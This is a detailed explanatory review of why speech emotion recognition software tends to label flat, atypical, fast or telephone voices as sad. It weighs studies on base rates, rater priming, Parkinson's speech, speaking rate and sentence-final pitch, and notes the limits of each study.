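Even with the right rates, the formula works only if neutral speech sounds the same in use as it did in training. If Paul's flat voice is unlike most neutral clips in the training data, the system might score him 99% sad and 1% neutral, and the formula would lower the sad score only to 77%. This kind of mismatch may partly explain the high share of sad labels on telephone speech, since a phone line changes how every caller sounds.

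The designer must also use the right value for π, which may differ from the proportions in the training data. Full class weights make a network behave roughly as though it had seen equal numbers of each emotion. MEDUSA's first training stage used the square roots of the full weights, which is like training on about 2.2 neutral clips for every sad one. If the designer assumes the wrong mix, the formula corrects too much or too little. Overconfident scores also cause errors, because the formula treats a score of 99% as a 99% chance of being right, even if such scores are right only 80% of the time.

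Some teams skip the formula and tune a threshold for each emotion on labeled data. Jon, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *MATER* that such thresholds often overfit, working on the tuning data but failing elsewhere. Their own system ranks all the clips by their probability for each emotion, then gives each clip the emotion for which it ranks highest. They designed this method for balanced test sets, where it reached a macro-F1 of 0.410. It would be a poor choice for everyday speech, because even in a batch of entirely neutral clips, one must rank first for sadness.

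### What the raters add

Base rates aside, the labels are uncertain. MSP-Podcast raters have no label for "tired" or "bored", and "other" was the winning label for fewer than 4% of the challenge's training clips. If raters use "sad" for voices that only sound tired, the network learns to do the same.

Raters often disagree as well. *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues, 2025) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.174 for the emotion categories in an earlier release of the corpus, far below the 0.41 that Busso and colleagues report for the whole corpus. The releases differ, and agreement figures also depend on the statistic used and the ratings included.

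Most teams discard clips on which annotators reached no agreement, which Feng and colleagues put at 19% of the challenge's training data. These teams' models therefore train without many of the clips that fall between neutral and sad, but an app still has to label users who speak that way.

Keeping these clips in training has had mixed results. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) predicts valence, arousal and dominance (how weak or strong a speaker sounds). Removing the "no agreement" and "other" clips from the training set lowered average agreement with raters only from 0.659 to 0.658. In the category task, Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues trained on each clip's full vote, which let them use about 20,000 clips without agreement. Switching to single labels cut the average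 macro-F1 of four models from 0.421 to 0.389, but one model barely changed. Some models also output the whole spread of raters' opinions.

A rating can also depend on what the rater heard just before, an effect psychologists call affective priming. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues looked for it in 890,851 annotations from MSP-Podcast and a smaller collection of Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts. Raters hear clips in random order, so the clips before Paul's sentence are unrelated to him. For each rating, they took the rater's scores from the previous two minutes and compared the new score with the other raters' average for that clip.

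Raters who had just given only low scores tended to score the next clip lower than other raters did, and those who had given only high scores tended to score it higher. There was little difference after neutral scores. Similarly, raters who had recently chosen only one emotion category were more likely to choose it again. In one example, after valence ratings of 1, 1 and 2, the next rating was about 0.69 points below the other raters' average. A shift of that size would move a neutral clip from 4, where most people would place it, to about 3.3, close to the 3 at which an app might switch from "neutral" to "sad".

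The effect on most final labels is probably small. One rater's shift of 0.69 moves a five-person average by only 0.14, and the other raters usually heard different clips beforehand. Only 616 valence ratings followed three or more low scores in a row, compared with 62,740 that followed a neutral run. The comparison also can't fully separate priming from habit, because a rater who always scores low will score low both before a given clip and on it. The German listeners in Han and colleagues' test similarly chose "sad" readily for both languages.

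Martinez-Lucas and colleagues then grouped the clips by how much priming they expected in the labels, and tested a system trained on the full training set. On a four-emotion task, its macro-F1 was 0.48 and 0.50 on the two groups with more expected priming, but about 0.41 on the groups with the least. Yet raters agreed far more on the least-primed groups, with a kappa of about 0.45, compared with 0.13 and 0.07 on the two more-primed groups. The researchers argue that priming pushes labels toward the extremes, and that systems predict extreme emotions more accurately than neutral ones. If so, a system can score higher on a benchmark by reproducing the raters' exaggerations, and the neutral clips with the most reliable labels are among those it classifies least accurately.

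## Flat, hoarse and unclear voices

Emotion training data mostly leaves out the way some people always speak. Parkinson's disease often makes a voice flatter and quieter, and cerebral palsy can slur consonants. Researchers call speech altered by such conditions atypical speech. *Affect Models Have Weak Generalizability to Atypical Speech*, by Narain, Romana and colleagues at Apple (2025), provides the most direct measurement of the neutral-to-sad error, based on running four emotion systems on thousands of atypical recordings.

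### How often systems call atypical speech sad

Narain and colleagues used 11,184 clips from 434 speakers in the Speech Accessibility Project, a University of Illinois collection of American English speech intended to improve speech recognition for people with disabilities. Of the speakers, 284 had Parkinson's disease, 78 had cerebral palsy and 53 had ALS, a disease of the nerve cells that control the muscles. Most of the others had Down syndrome.

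Speech-language pathologists had rated the clips from 1 to 7 for intelligibility, harshness (a rough voice quality) and monopitch (unusually little variation in pitch). The speakers answered open questions in some clips and read aloud sentences from novels or commands for a digital assistant in the rest.

Nobody had labeled the clips for emotion, so the read speech was the part useful for spotting errors. People reading a command aloud rarely have an emotion to express, and when the researchers listened to samples of the read clips, they found them overwhelmingly neutral. They therefore treated a "sad" label on read speech as a probable mistake. For comparison, they used typical speakers' sentences from Common Voice, a public speech collection, and typical speakers' commands from VCVA, a smaller collection.

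The table shows, for three of the systems, the share of clips of read speech that each labeled sad. Odyssey is the baseline system from the 2024 contest of that name, a WavLM model trained on MSP-Podcast. Emotion2Vec's classifier was trained on IEMOCAP. GPT-4o-audio-preview is an OpenAI speech language model, which the researchers prompted to pick one of seven labels.

| Read clips | Odyssey | Emotion2Vec | GPT-4o-audio-preview |
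|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, more monopitch | 86% | 55% | 13% |
| Sentences, less monopitch | 72% | 39% | 4% |
| Sentences, typical speakers | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Commands, more monopitch | 76% | 51% | 21% |
| Commands, less monopitch | 48% | 31% | 5% |
| Commands, typical speakers | 4% | 21% | 1% |

Odyssey labeled only 2% of the more monopitch sentences neutral. For these speakers, its "sad" label is almost no evidence that they are sad. Averaged over all the groups, Odyssey called 78% of the project's read sentences sad. At that rate, the precision formula from the previous section implies that only about 4% of its "sad" labels would be correct, assuming that 3% of clips are sad, 90% are neutral, and the system detects every sad speaker. At the 4% error rate for typical speakers, 45% would be correct.

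The fourth system, SpeechBrain, was trained only on IEMOCAP's acted speech and made a different mistake. In the answers to open questions, it labeled 53% of the more monopitch clips happy, compared with 33% of the less monopitch ones. Its figures for read speech aren't usable because the published table repeats Emotion2Vec's numbers in SpeechBrain's columns. Narain and colleagues suggest that how the emotional speech in a training corpus was obtained may determine which emotion an unfamiliar voice resembles.

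The two other ratings also mattered, though less consistently. This table gives the gap, in percentage points, between how often a system said "sad" for the more atypical and the less atypical clips:

| More atypical group | Odyssey, sentences | Odyssey, commands | GPT-4o, sentences | GPT-4o, commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less intelligible | 8 | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Harsher | 4 | 20 | 4 | 11 |
| More monopitch | 14 | 28 | 9 | 16 |

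Monopitch made the largest difference for Odyssey and unclear pronunciation for GPT-4o, which fits a system that relies partly on recognizing the words. The evidence for hoarse voices from read sentences is weak, because the four-point difference is barely more than the margin of error. Someone with advanced Parkinson's may have a voice that is flat, hoarse and hard to understand at once. Because the researchers split the clips by one rating at a time, they can't say how much each trait contributes on its own.

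GPT-4o had low "sad" rates but still did not handle these voices well. It labeled about half of the project's read sentences neutral, compared with 91% of the Common Voice ones. It labeled about 12% of the project's sentences "happy" and gave about 30% another emotion or no usable label. Sometimes it answered the clip instead of classifying it, with replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't adjust the volume."

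### Why the size of the effect is uncertain

The gap between the two collections is much bigger than the gap between grades of atypical speech. The share of sentences that Odyssey labeled sad was 14 percentage points higher for the more monopitch speakers than for the less monopitch ones, but even the less monopitch group was 68 points above Common Voice.

Narain and colleagues conclude that even mild atypicality confuses the systems. They may well be right, because the less monopitch group isn't a healthy control group. The project accepted only people with an audible impairment, according to Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility*. By October 2023, 746 people with Parkinson's had registered for a screening interview, and clinicians had turned away 463 of them because they sounded normal. A speaker in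 the less monopitch group could also be hoarse or hard to understand.

But the collections differ in other ways too. The project's speakers recorded at home on their own equipment, and the clinicians told them not to perform and to use the "at-home voice" they would use on the couch with family after a long day. That is close to asking for low arousal, and "sad" is the only clearly low-arousal emotion on Odyssey's list.

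The clips were also about twice as long, which could reflect slower speech, longer prompts or both. Read sentences averaged 9.0 seconds, compared with 4.7 in Common Voice, and commands averaged 5.0 seconds, compared with 2.4 in VCVA.

The sentences are also not all neutral in content. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues give the example "'Oh, I'm not going to call you Stubby Toes anymore!' laughed Sister." A speaker is more likely to read such a line cheerfully than sadly, but it weakens the assumption that every emotion label on this speech is a mistake.

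Age is harder to control for. Voices become harsher and breathier with age, and most people with Parkinson's are older adults. The Speech Accessibility Project releases age and gender only as totals, according to its *FAQ on using our data*, so nobody outside the project can match its speakers to typical speakers of the same age.

Recording conditions alone can produce surprising results in this field. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) tested five collections of clinical speech for the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. In four of the collections, they trained classifiers to separate patients from healthy speakers, or depressed speakers from non-depressed ones, first using the full recordings and then using only the parts in which nobody was speaking.

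On TORGO, a collection of speech from people with cerebral palsy or ALS and from healthy controls, the classifier with wav2vec 2.0 vectors reached an F1 score of 0.90 from the silences and 0.87 from the full recordings. Silences can reveal the room, the microphone and the recording level, but not slurred consonants. In a fifth collection, which contains only speech from people who stutter, the silences alone were enough to identify where a recording was made, with an F1 of 0.89.

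The TORGO score is rough, since the collection has 15 speakers and the researchers held out only about a fifth of them for testing. Silence was also much less useful in one of the Parkinson's collections, where it scored 0.46, compared with 0.74 for the full recordings. Jouaiti and Ma didn't test the Speech Accessibility Project or any emotion system. Still, the patients and controls in TORGO belonged to the same collection, while Narain and colleagues took their typical speakers from other collections. They trimmed the silence from the start and end of each clip, but this doesn't remove background noise during the speech.

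The comparison within the project is much safer because everybody followed the same instructions. All three systems in the first table labeled speakers with more monopitch voices "sad" more often, for both sentences and commands. The published margins of error are somewhat too narrow because they treat the clips as independent, when each speaker contributed about 26. A system that misreads one person will probably misread most of that person's clips.

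A flatter voice seems to make a "sad" label more likely, by roughly 14 to 28 points for Odyssey. The other 68 points in the sentence comparison reflect an unknown mix of mild impairment, age, instructions, equipment and content. Separating these effects would require recordings of older people without speech impairments, made at home with the same prompts and instructions.

Paul belongs to neither group. His pitch varies little, but a clinician would call his voice normal, and the project's rules would have excluded him. The results for monopitch speakers make his complaint more plausible, but they don't measure how often people like him have the same problem.

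### Telephone speech

Odyssey also labeled 40% of clips from Switchboard as sad, compared with 9% for Emotion2Vec and 7% for GPT-4o. Switchboard is a collection of phone calls in which American strangers chat about set topics such as public education or taxes. Narain and colleagues had no emotion labels for these calls, and some callers may have sounded sad, so these percentages can't show which system was wrong.

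Several of the same researchers then collected the missing labels. Romana, Narain and colleagues (2025), in *Switchboard-Affect*, had six trained graders judge each of 10,000 Switchboard clips, and the graders reached a consensus on the main emotion for 67% of them. The table shows how four systems did against that consensus. The precision figures follow from the published recall and F1 scores:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

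| System | Recall for neutral | Recall for sad | Precision for sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odyssey | 29% | 94% | 26% |
| Emotion2Vec | 78% | 40% | 45% |
| Whisper-GRU | 94% | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 95% | 61% | 61% |

Odyssey correctly labeled nearly all the sad clips, but about three in four of its "sad" labels were wrong, and it recognized fewer than a third of the neutral clips. These clips came from typical speakers, so Odyssey overpredicts sadness in conversational speech generally, and atypical voices make the problem worse.

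Whisper-GRU was trained on the same podcast corpus as Odyssey and recognized 94% of the neutral clips. It learned from the full distribution of raters' votes, while Odyssey learned only from the winning label. The two systems also use different pre-trained models, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered. Still, training on podcast data doesn't always make a system mistake neutral speech for sad.

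Romana and colleagues, like the builders of MSP-Podcast, picked clips that software had flagged as emotional, so every system in the table probably has lower precision on everyday calls.

Romana and colleagues gave graders a guide that describes the sound of sadness as "Dull, Flat, Somber" and lists a monotone voice as a sign of low arousal. They let graders overrule the guide and told them to go by their overall impression. But a person whose voice is always flat matches the guide's description of sadness even without saying anything sad, and a system trained on labels like these would learn the same association.

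Quiet speakers run a similar risk. Romana and colleagues found that sad clips were quieter and lower in pitch than neutral clips from the same speakers. Software that doesn't rescale the volume could therefore mistake a permanently quiet person for a sad one. This mechanism is plausible, but neither Apple study tested loudness separately.

### Creaky and breathy voices

Patients differ from other speakers in many ways, but synthetic speech lets researchers change one thing and leave the rest alone. In *Lost in Phonation*, Lameris, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues (2025) cloned the voices of real speakers and produced each sentence in an ordinary voice, a breathy voice, a creaky voice (the low, crackling sound also called vocal fry) and a voice that turned creaky only toward the end. The software kept pitch and timing the same in all four.

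One study tested an emotion system based on wav2vec 2.0 on voices cloned from 40 Ohio speakers. None of the altered versions meaningfully raised the chance of a "sad" label. Breathy speech got more "calm" and "neutral" labels, and creaky speech got fewer "fearful" and "happy" ones.

This is the cleanest experiment on voice quality here, and it is evidence against the idea that software labels any unusual voice as sad. The result may not generalize, though, because Lameris and colleagues tested only one emotion system, and its eight emotions include "calm", an option that Odyssey lacks. The experiment also held pitch constant, so it can't show the effect of monopitch, and it tested breathiness and creak rather than the harshness that the clinicians rated.

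Lameris and colleagues also found that OpenAI's real-time speech system called every speaker male when asked for the speaker's gender. If GPT-4o-audio-preview shares this weakness, its low "sad" rates on flat voices may be partly due to the model making little use of the sound.

GPT-4o seems to make some use of the sound. On the Switchboard clips that graders labeled sad, it chose "sadness" 42% of the time when Romana and colleagues gave it only a transcript, and the audio version chose it 61% of the time. The two runs used different versions of the model, so the comparison is only rough. GPT-4o is also an old model, and its results are weak evidence about the speech language models of late 2026.

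### What people hear in Parkinson's speech

People misjudge these voices as well. In *Impressions of parkinsonian patients from their recorded voices*, Pitcairn, Clemie and colleagues (1990) played recorded interviews with four Parkinson's patients and four heart patients to 16 untrained listeners. The listeners found the Parkinson's patients cold, withdrawn and anxious, and thought they were enjoying the interview less than the heart patients. The two patient groups did not differ on a depression questionnaire or a mood checklist, but they differed in their pauses and in how much their pitch varied.

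This study was exploratory, with four patients, but a later one had similar results. Jaywant and Pell (2010) recorded older adults with and without Parkinson's describing scenes. According to McGill University, where they did the work, listeners who didn't know who was ill found the speakers with Parkinson's less interested, involved, happy and friendly.

Rating a voice as less happy on a scale differs from choosing the word "sad" from a list, however. Biassoni, Gnerre and colleagues (2022), in *How does prosodic deficit impact naïve listeners recognition of emotion?*, ran a test closer to what the software does. Speakers with Parkinson's and healthy speakers read stories designed to call up fear, anger, happiness, disgust, sadness or no emotion. Each story contained the same Italian sentence, meaning "It is not possible, not now". Thirty students heard 36 of the recordings of that sentence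 and chose from 11 labels.

Before the test, three experts had divided the Parkinson's speakers into a group with some expressiveness left and a group with feeble, unmodulated voices. This is how often the students picked each label, whether or not it was right:

| Label chosen | Healthy speakers | Parkinson's, more expressive | Parkinson's, flattest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8% | 7% | 20% |
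| Sadness | 14% | 14% | 15% |

Listeners answered "neutral" far more often for the flattest voices, but "sadness" hardly more often. Odyssey did the reverse with monopitch speakers. The students' error rate was 80% for the flattest group and 48% for the healthy speakers, so they judged the flat voices poorly even though they hardly increased their use of "sadness".

The comparison with Odyssey is loose because Biassoni and colleagues used acted Italian speech and reported totals for each label, not how often listeners heard a neutral clip as sad. Their list also offered "nostalgia" and "compassion", which listeners may sometimes have chosen instead of "sadness". But if listeners usually hear a flat voice as emotionless, a good part of Odyssey's error doesn't come from copying human judgments.

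Other studies of human listeners suggest something similar. Biassoni and colleagues cite work by Pell and colleagues (2006) in which listeners heard sad sentences from speakers with Parkinson's as either sad or neutral, so they missed some of the sadness. In *Assessment of Prosodic Communicative Efficiency in Parkinson's Disease*, Martens, Van Nuffelen and colleagues (2011) had three professional listeners judge 18 Dutch speakers with the disease and 18 without. Biassoni and colleagues report that the listeners found no difference in how well the two groups conveyed emotion.

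Experience may help with the misjudgments that remain. *Reformulating Psychological Difficulties in People with Parkinson's Disease*, a review, notes that carers often misread how people with the disease feel, and that experienced professionals are less likely than novices to overestimate how neurotic these patients are. Professionals who have met many people with Parkinson's have learned to discount the flat delivery, but software trained without such speakers has no data from which to learn this.

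### Autism and Alzheimer's disease

Results for Parkinson's don't carry over to every unusual voice. *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech (2026)* summarizes research in which autistic speakers' pitch may be especially varied or exaggerated, and is sometimes flat, although people often describe autistic speech as flat. *Cross-linguistic Prosodic Analysis of Autistic and Non-autistic Child Speech (2026)* compared children speaking Finnish, French and Slovak and found that the autistic children's voices were less breathy and varied more in loudness, neither of which belongs to the classic profile of sadness.

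Odyssey might well treat an autistic speaker with a flat voice like a monopitch speaker with Parkinson's, and it might classify an expressive autistic speaker as happy or angry. These are guesses, because neither study ran emotion software on the children's speech.

Alzheimer's disease may create a different error. In *DementiaBank-Emotion (2026)*, people labeled the emotions of speakers with Alzheimer's and of healthy speakers. They heard emotion in 16.9% of the Alzheimer's speech and 5.7% of the healthy speech. Much of the laughter was a way to save face when a speaker got stuck, and the researchers warn that a classifier trained on healthy speech might mistake it for joy.

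### Two attempted remedies

Narain and colleagues tried to improve the systems in two ways. One was fine-tuning, which means training an existing system further on new data, in this case atypical speech. They had no human emotion labels for this speech, so they asked GPT-4o to rate the valence of each transcript on a scale from 1 to 5. They then trained a valence-predicting version of Odyssey to reproduce those ratings from the audio.

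They checked the result on speakers outside the training set, using the ordinary correlation between the system's valence scores and GPT-4o's.

| Clips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Less intelligible | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| More intelligible | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| More monopitch | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Less monopitch | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Harsher | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Less harsh | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Switchboard | 0.45 | 0.46 |

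The system improved on every kind of atypical speech and got no worse on typical phone calls, which is encouraging for a method that needs so few resources. It still did much worse on the least intelligible speakers than on the others.

It's unclear whether fine-tuning would stop neutral people from being labeled sad. The fine-tuned system predicts valence, and the "sad" labels in the first table came from a separate classifier that the researchers didn't change. Ordinary correlation, unlike the concordance coefficient, ignores a constant error, so it wouldn't reveal whether the system scored every speaker with Parkinson's a full point too negative. The same GPT-4o method produced the training and test ratings, so some of the gain may come from learning to imitate how GPT-4o rates. Those ratings come from the words alone, and GPT-4o's valence ratings of written text had a concordance coefficient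 of only 0.57 with human ratings.

As a second remedy, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt asking GPT-4o-audio-preview to take the speaker's unusual voice into account, with whichever descriptions applied from "more harsh", "more monopitch" and "less intelligible". The share of read clips that the model labeled neutral rose from 51% to 53% in one category and from 78% to 81% in the other. The paper calls both categories digital assistant commands, but the lower pair fits the read sentences. This is a small improvement at best, and Narain and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on the words too much for a description of the voice to make a difference.

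A more detailed prompt may not help much either. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition (2026)* tested prompts for a different task, transcribing the speech of people with conditions that affect the muscles used for talking. Some prompts named the speaker's diagnosis and explained how it tends to change speech, and the fullest also gave clinical ratings of the individual voice. As the title indicates, the models failed to make good use of the extra information. A written description also leaves out the sound of the speaker's neutral voice, which a listener who knows them would recognize. Some systems try to supply it by enrolling each user with a short recording.

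## Fast speech and sentence-final pitch

Paul speaks quickly as well as flatly. *Cueing musical emotions*, a study of piano pieces by Bach and Chopin that also reviews work on speech, gives the usual rule that faster rates convey happiness and slower rates sadness. By that rule, software should label fast speakers like Paul sad less often than slow ones. If it labels them sad more often, something else in their voices must outweigh the speed.

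Paul also lowers his pitch on "Thursday", as most English speakers do at the end of a statement. Researchers have linked falling pitch with sadness too, so his sentence endings could lead a system to label him sad even if his speed doesn't.

### Measuring speed

Speech rate includes pauses, while articulation rate excludes them. Hallur, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, measured both in about 3,000 hours of two-person English conversation. The median speech rate was 176 words per minute and the median articulation rate was 238, because people spent about a quarter of the time pausing.

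Paul says six words in a second and a half, or 240 words per minute. That is very fast compared with ordinary speech rates, but those rates include pauses and his clip has none. His articulation rate, which excludes pauses, is about average.

One sentence is also too short to show how fast a person usually speaks. Hallur and colleagues used only stretches of speech longer than 12.1 seconds, because earlier research had found that estimates of speaking rate take about that long to stabilize. A system given a second and a half of speech can't tell a fast talker from someone who said one sentence quickly.

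### Do sad people speak more slowly?

In English, the difference in speed between sad and neutral speech may be very small. In *Time Out of Mind*, Kaur and Tuttosi (2023) measured how much actors vary their speed with emotion so that synthetic voices could do the same. They used CREMA-D, in which 91 actors read 12 everyday sentences in six emotions, and kept the 3,413 clips on which listeners agreed reasonably well.

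Angry speech differed in rate from every other emotion. Sad and neutral speech did not differ reliably (p = 0.76). The gap between them was less than a tenth of the gap between neutral and angry speech, though the data are compatible with a gap up to about a third as large. Rates also varied between actors. The slower timing that Geng and colleagues found in sad speech came mostly from Chinese recordings, so it may not be a useful cue in English.

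Research on depression also suggests a small difference in speaking rate. *Optimizing Speech-Input Length for Speaker-Independent Depression Classification* (2025) reports that speakers with depression were only about 5 words per minute slower than those without, in recordings that averaged 143 words per minute. Depression is not the same as sounding sad, but a 3% difference would be hard to detect in one person's voice.

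Changing the speed of a recording is a more direct test, because the words and the speaker stay the same. Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2021), in *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation to Improve the Performance of Emotion Recognition*, altered 900 clips from IEMOCAP in various ways and paid online workers to compare each altered clip with its original. One change was to play the whole clip at 1.25 or 0.75 times normal speed. The workers heard a different level of arousal in 13% of clips at one speed and 28% at the other, but a different valence in only 3% and 6%. A misprint in the paper gives both speeds as 1.25 times normal, so it's unclear which figures belong to the faster clips.

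The direction of the change is clear, though. Faster clips sounded more aroused and slower ones less, which should make a fast speaker sound less sad.

A sped-up recording is not quite the same as a person talking fast. According to *Don't speak too fast!*, a study of how children process rapid speech, people who speed up naturally move their tongue and lips less accurately, blur neighboring sounds together and sometimes drop sounds. Speeding up a recording does none of this and can leave the pitch and spectrum unchanged, so Jaiswal and Mower Provost's result covers the effect of tempo alone.

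### Errors on fast speech

Emotion recognition software makes more mistakes on fast speech. The clearest figures come from *VowelPrompt* (Wang, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to give a language model information about a voice as text instead of audio. Its software finds each vowel in the recording and measures the level, slope and variation of its pitch, the level and variation of its loudness, and its length. It adjusts these measurements for the speaker and the type of vowel, sorts each into one of five grades and writes the grades out in words, such as "high pitch" or "low volume". The language model reads these descriptions along with the transcript and chooses an emotion.

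Wang and colleagues divided test clips from MELD, a dataset of dialogue from the TV series *Friends*, by how many speech sounds the speaker produced per second. They compared VowelPrompt with SpeechCueLLM, an earlier method that describes the voice once for the whole sentence. They scored both by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each emotion and gives common emotions more weight.

| Speech sounds per second | SpeechCueLLM | VowelPrompt |
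|---|---|---|
| 6.0 or fewer | 68.21 | 71.08 |
| 6.0 to 8.5 | 67.44 | 69.61 |
| More than 8.5 | 64.19 | 67.25 |

Scores fell from the slowest group to the fastest, by 4.0 points for SpeechCueLLM and 3.8 for VowelPrompt. Paul's sentence has about 21 speech sounds in 1.5 seconds, so it would be in the fastest group.

These scores show more errors on fast speech, but not whether the extra errors were "sad" labels. Labeling neutral lines as angry, or happy lines as neutral, would also have lowered the scores. The speed groups may also differ in their mix of emotions, since sitcom characters who talk fast are often excited or panicking. Wang and colleagues don't break down the results by emotion for the three speeds.

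Badly placed vowel boundaries are a possible cause, because short vowels are harder to locate, but VowelPrompt lost only half a point when Wang and colleagues deliberately misplaced 15% of the boundaries. Removing vowel length, the measurement closest to tempo, lowered the score by only 0.4 points on MELD and 0.2 on IEMOCAP, although the other measurements and the transcript may have compensated.

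In another test, Wang and colleagues kept the transcripts of happy IEMOCAP clips but replaced the voice descriptions with ones from sad clips. The share that VowelPrompt labeled sad rose from 19% to 46%, so the voice description can push this system toward "sad" even when the words stay the same. But they swapped all six measurements at once and started from happy speech, so the test doesn't show how a change of tempo would affect a neutral clip.

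Jaiswal and Mower Provost tested a different kind of system, which sorts clips into low, medium and high arousal or valence. They sped up one random stretch of each clip by a factor of 1.25. This rarely changed the emotion that people heard, but the system's average recall fell by 0.09 for arousal, from 0.67, and by 0.12 for valence, from 0.59. Again, the figures don't show which way the errors went. They excluded clips whose overall speed had been changed, because those changes had altered what people heard.

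I found no study that breaks down a system's errors by both speaking rate and emotion. The claim that software labels fast speech as sad therefore has no direct measurements to support it, unlike the claim about flat voices.

### How a fast speaker could still be called sad

The explanations below are inferences. They combine results from separate studies, and none of those studies tested them on fast speakers.

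The most likely explanation is that other features matter more than speed. Hallur and colleagues ran an emotion model on their conversations to predict each speaker's arousal and compared the predictions with measured features of the speech. Predicted arousal correlated weakly with speech rate (rank correlation 0.19) and much more strongly with variation in pitch (0.54). Because the arousal values came from a model, these correlations are weak evidence of how the speakers felt, but they do show what one emotion model responds to.

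As a rough illustration, suppose the two features were independent and arousal depended on them in a straight line. Measuring everything in standard deviations from the average:

predicted arousal ≈ 0.19 × speech rate + 0.54 × pitch variation

A speaker who is one standard deviation faster than average and one standard deviation flatter would score 0.19 − 0.54 = −0.35, so the model would place him below average in arousal despite his speed. To cancel the flatness, he would have to be 2.9 standard deviations faster than average. That is roughly 260 words per minute with pauses included, and three-quarters of the recordings were below 196.

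Hallur and colleagues published the correlations but not this equation, and the real relationship is certainly messier. They measured pitch variation in hertz, and on that scale women's voices vary almost twice as much as men's (a median of 27.8 versus 15.0), so part of the 0.54 may reflect the speaker's sex. Still, the arithmetic is consistent with the results of Narain and colleagues, in which flatter voices received more "sad" labels.

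Talking fast may also flatten the voice by itself, since the speaker has less time to raise and lower the pitch on each syllable. If so, the faster tempo would suggest higher arousal while the flatter pitch would suggest lower arousal, and the model might respond more to the pitch.

Fast speech may also be mistaken for sadness because people who talk fast pronounce sounds less precisely. Kaur and Tuttosi reproduce a summary of older research that lists "slurring" as a typical feature of sad speech. GPT-4o-audio-preview more often labeled the less intelligible speakers in the Speech Accessibility Project as sad, though their speech was far less clear than ordinary fast speech.

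Class weights, which push ambiguous clips toward "sad", could also contribute. If fast speech makes a network less certain, it would mislabel more neutral clips, some of them as "sad", even without any link between speed and sadness.

Quietness is a weaker candidate, because many networks rescale the volume.

Results on MELD, a dataset of sitcom dialogue, don't support the idea that fast speakers are misread because their clips are shorter and contain less sound to judge. When GPT-4o read VowelPrompt's descriptions without any further training, its weighted F1 was 68 on clips shorter than a second and 58 on clips longer than three seconds. Short sitcom lines may be easy for other reasons, since the transcript alone gave nearly the same score on the shortest clips. These results also can't show whether short clips cause errors in a system that works from sound alone.

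### Fixed cutoffs for speed

Some systems use the same speech-rate cutoff for every speaker. Dhamyal, Elizalde and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Emotions with Acoustic Property Prompts for Speech Emotion Recognition*, trained a network to match recordings with short written descriptions. To write the descriptions automatically, they sorted every clip into "low" or "high" speech rate at 3.12 syllables per second, then added the emotion from the clip's existing label. A fast angry clip became "high speech rate anger". The cutoff determines which clips the network learns to group as slow or fast, but not their emotion labels.

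Many ordinary speakers are always above that threshold. In *Non linear time compression of clear and normal speech at high rates* (2019), a woman read 400 sentences at her normal speed and then as fast as she could while remaining intelligible. Her fast reading averaged 8.1 syllables per second, 1.55 times her normal rate of about 5.2. She would have to slow down by 40% before the 2022 system described her as slow. If sadness slowed her by 10%, the system would still describe her rate as "high".

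Someone who normally speaks at 3 syllables per second has the opposite problem, because the system classifies even his neutral speech as slow. If the network learns that slow speech is often sad, he is more likely than she is to be falsely labeled "sad". Paul speaks at 5.3 syllables per second, which is well on the fast side. A fixed cutoff would therefore lead us to expect false "sad" labels for slow neutral speakers, but not for fast ones.

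Fixed cutoffs also seem to transfer poorly between collections. Dhamyal and colleagues trained a network on five emotion collections, using descriptions that combined speed, pitch and loudness, and tested it on a sixth. On RAVDESS it reached 28% accuracy, compared with 38% when the descriptions contained only the name of the emotion. On CREMA-D the two accuracies were almost equal, at 33% and 35%. Dhamyal and colleagues attribute this to acoustic differences between the collections. After further training on RAVDESS, the fuller descriptions did better, at 72% against 69%. When each type of description was used alone, pitch helped most, followed by loudness and then the two measures of speed.

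### How sentences end

An English speaker's pitch usually drifts downward over a statement and drops further on the last syllables, toward the bottom of the speaker's range. Phoneticians call the extra drop final lowering. The bottom of the range stays fairly constant for each person but can differ greatly between people. When Paul's voice falls to 80 Hz on a final "Thursday", the pitch is low compared with most people's but ordinary for him.

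The pitch at the end of a sentence carries grammatical information. *Speech Repairs, Intonational Boundaries and Discourse Markers* summarizes the linguist Janet Pierrehumbert's influential model, which describes English intonation as a series of high and low tones. The last tone, called the boundary tone, determines how the pitch ends, and a speaker can turn a statement into a question by ending it high. "The meeting has moved to Thursday?" uses the same words as Paul's sentence with a different boundary tone.

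However, English questions that begin with words like "when" or "how" commonly end with falling pitch. An answer can also end with a slight rise, as in an English interview that *Prosody* (2017) analyzes.

Some speakers also end ordinary statements with a rise. Linguists call this uptalk, and it is common in Australia, New Zealand and North America. In Belfast English, a rise is the usual ending for a statement. Accent could therefore bias a system that treated a final fall as a sign of sadness, since it would label a Belfast speaker and a London speaker differently when they read the same sentence.

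### What listeners hear in the ending

Juslin and Laukka's review seems to strongly support a connection between falling pitch and sadness. Pitch fell in all 11 of the reviewed studies that described the pitch contour (the path of pitch over time) of sad speech. It rose in all seven such studies of joy, all six of fear and six of the eight of anger.

Bänziger and Scherer (2005), in *The role of intonation in emotional expressions*, point out that only 25 of the review's 104 studies described or manipulated pitch contours, and that many of the descriptions amount to a general rise or fall over the sentence. Pitch normally falls in neutral statements too, so finding a fall in every study of sadness doesn't show that a fall distinguishes sad from neutral speech.

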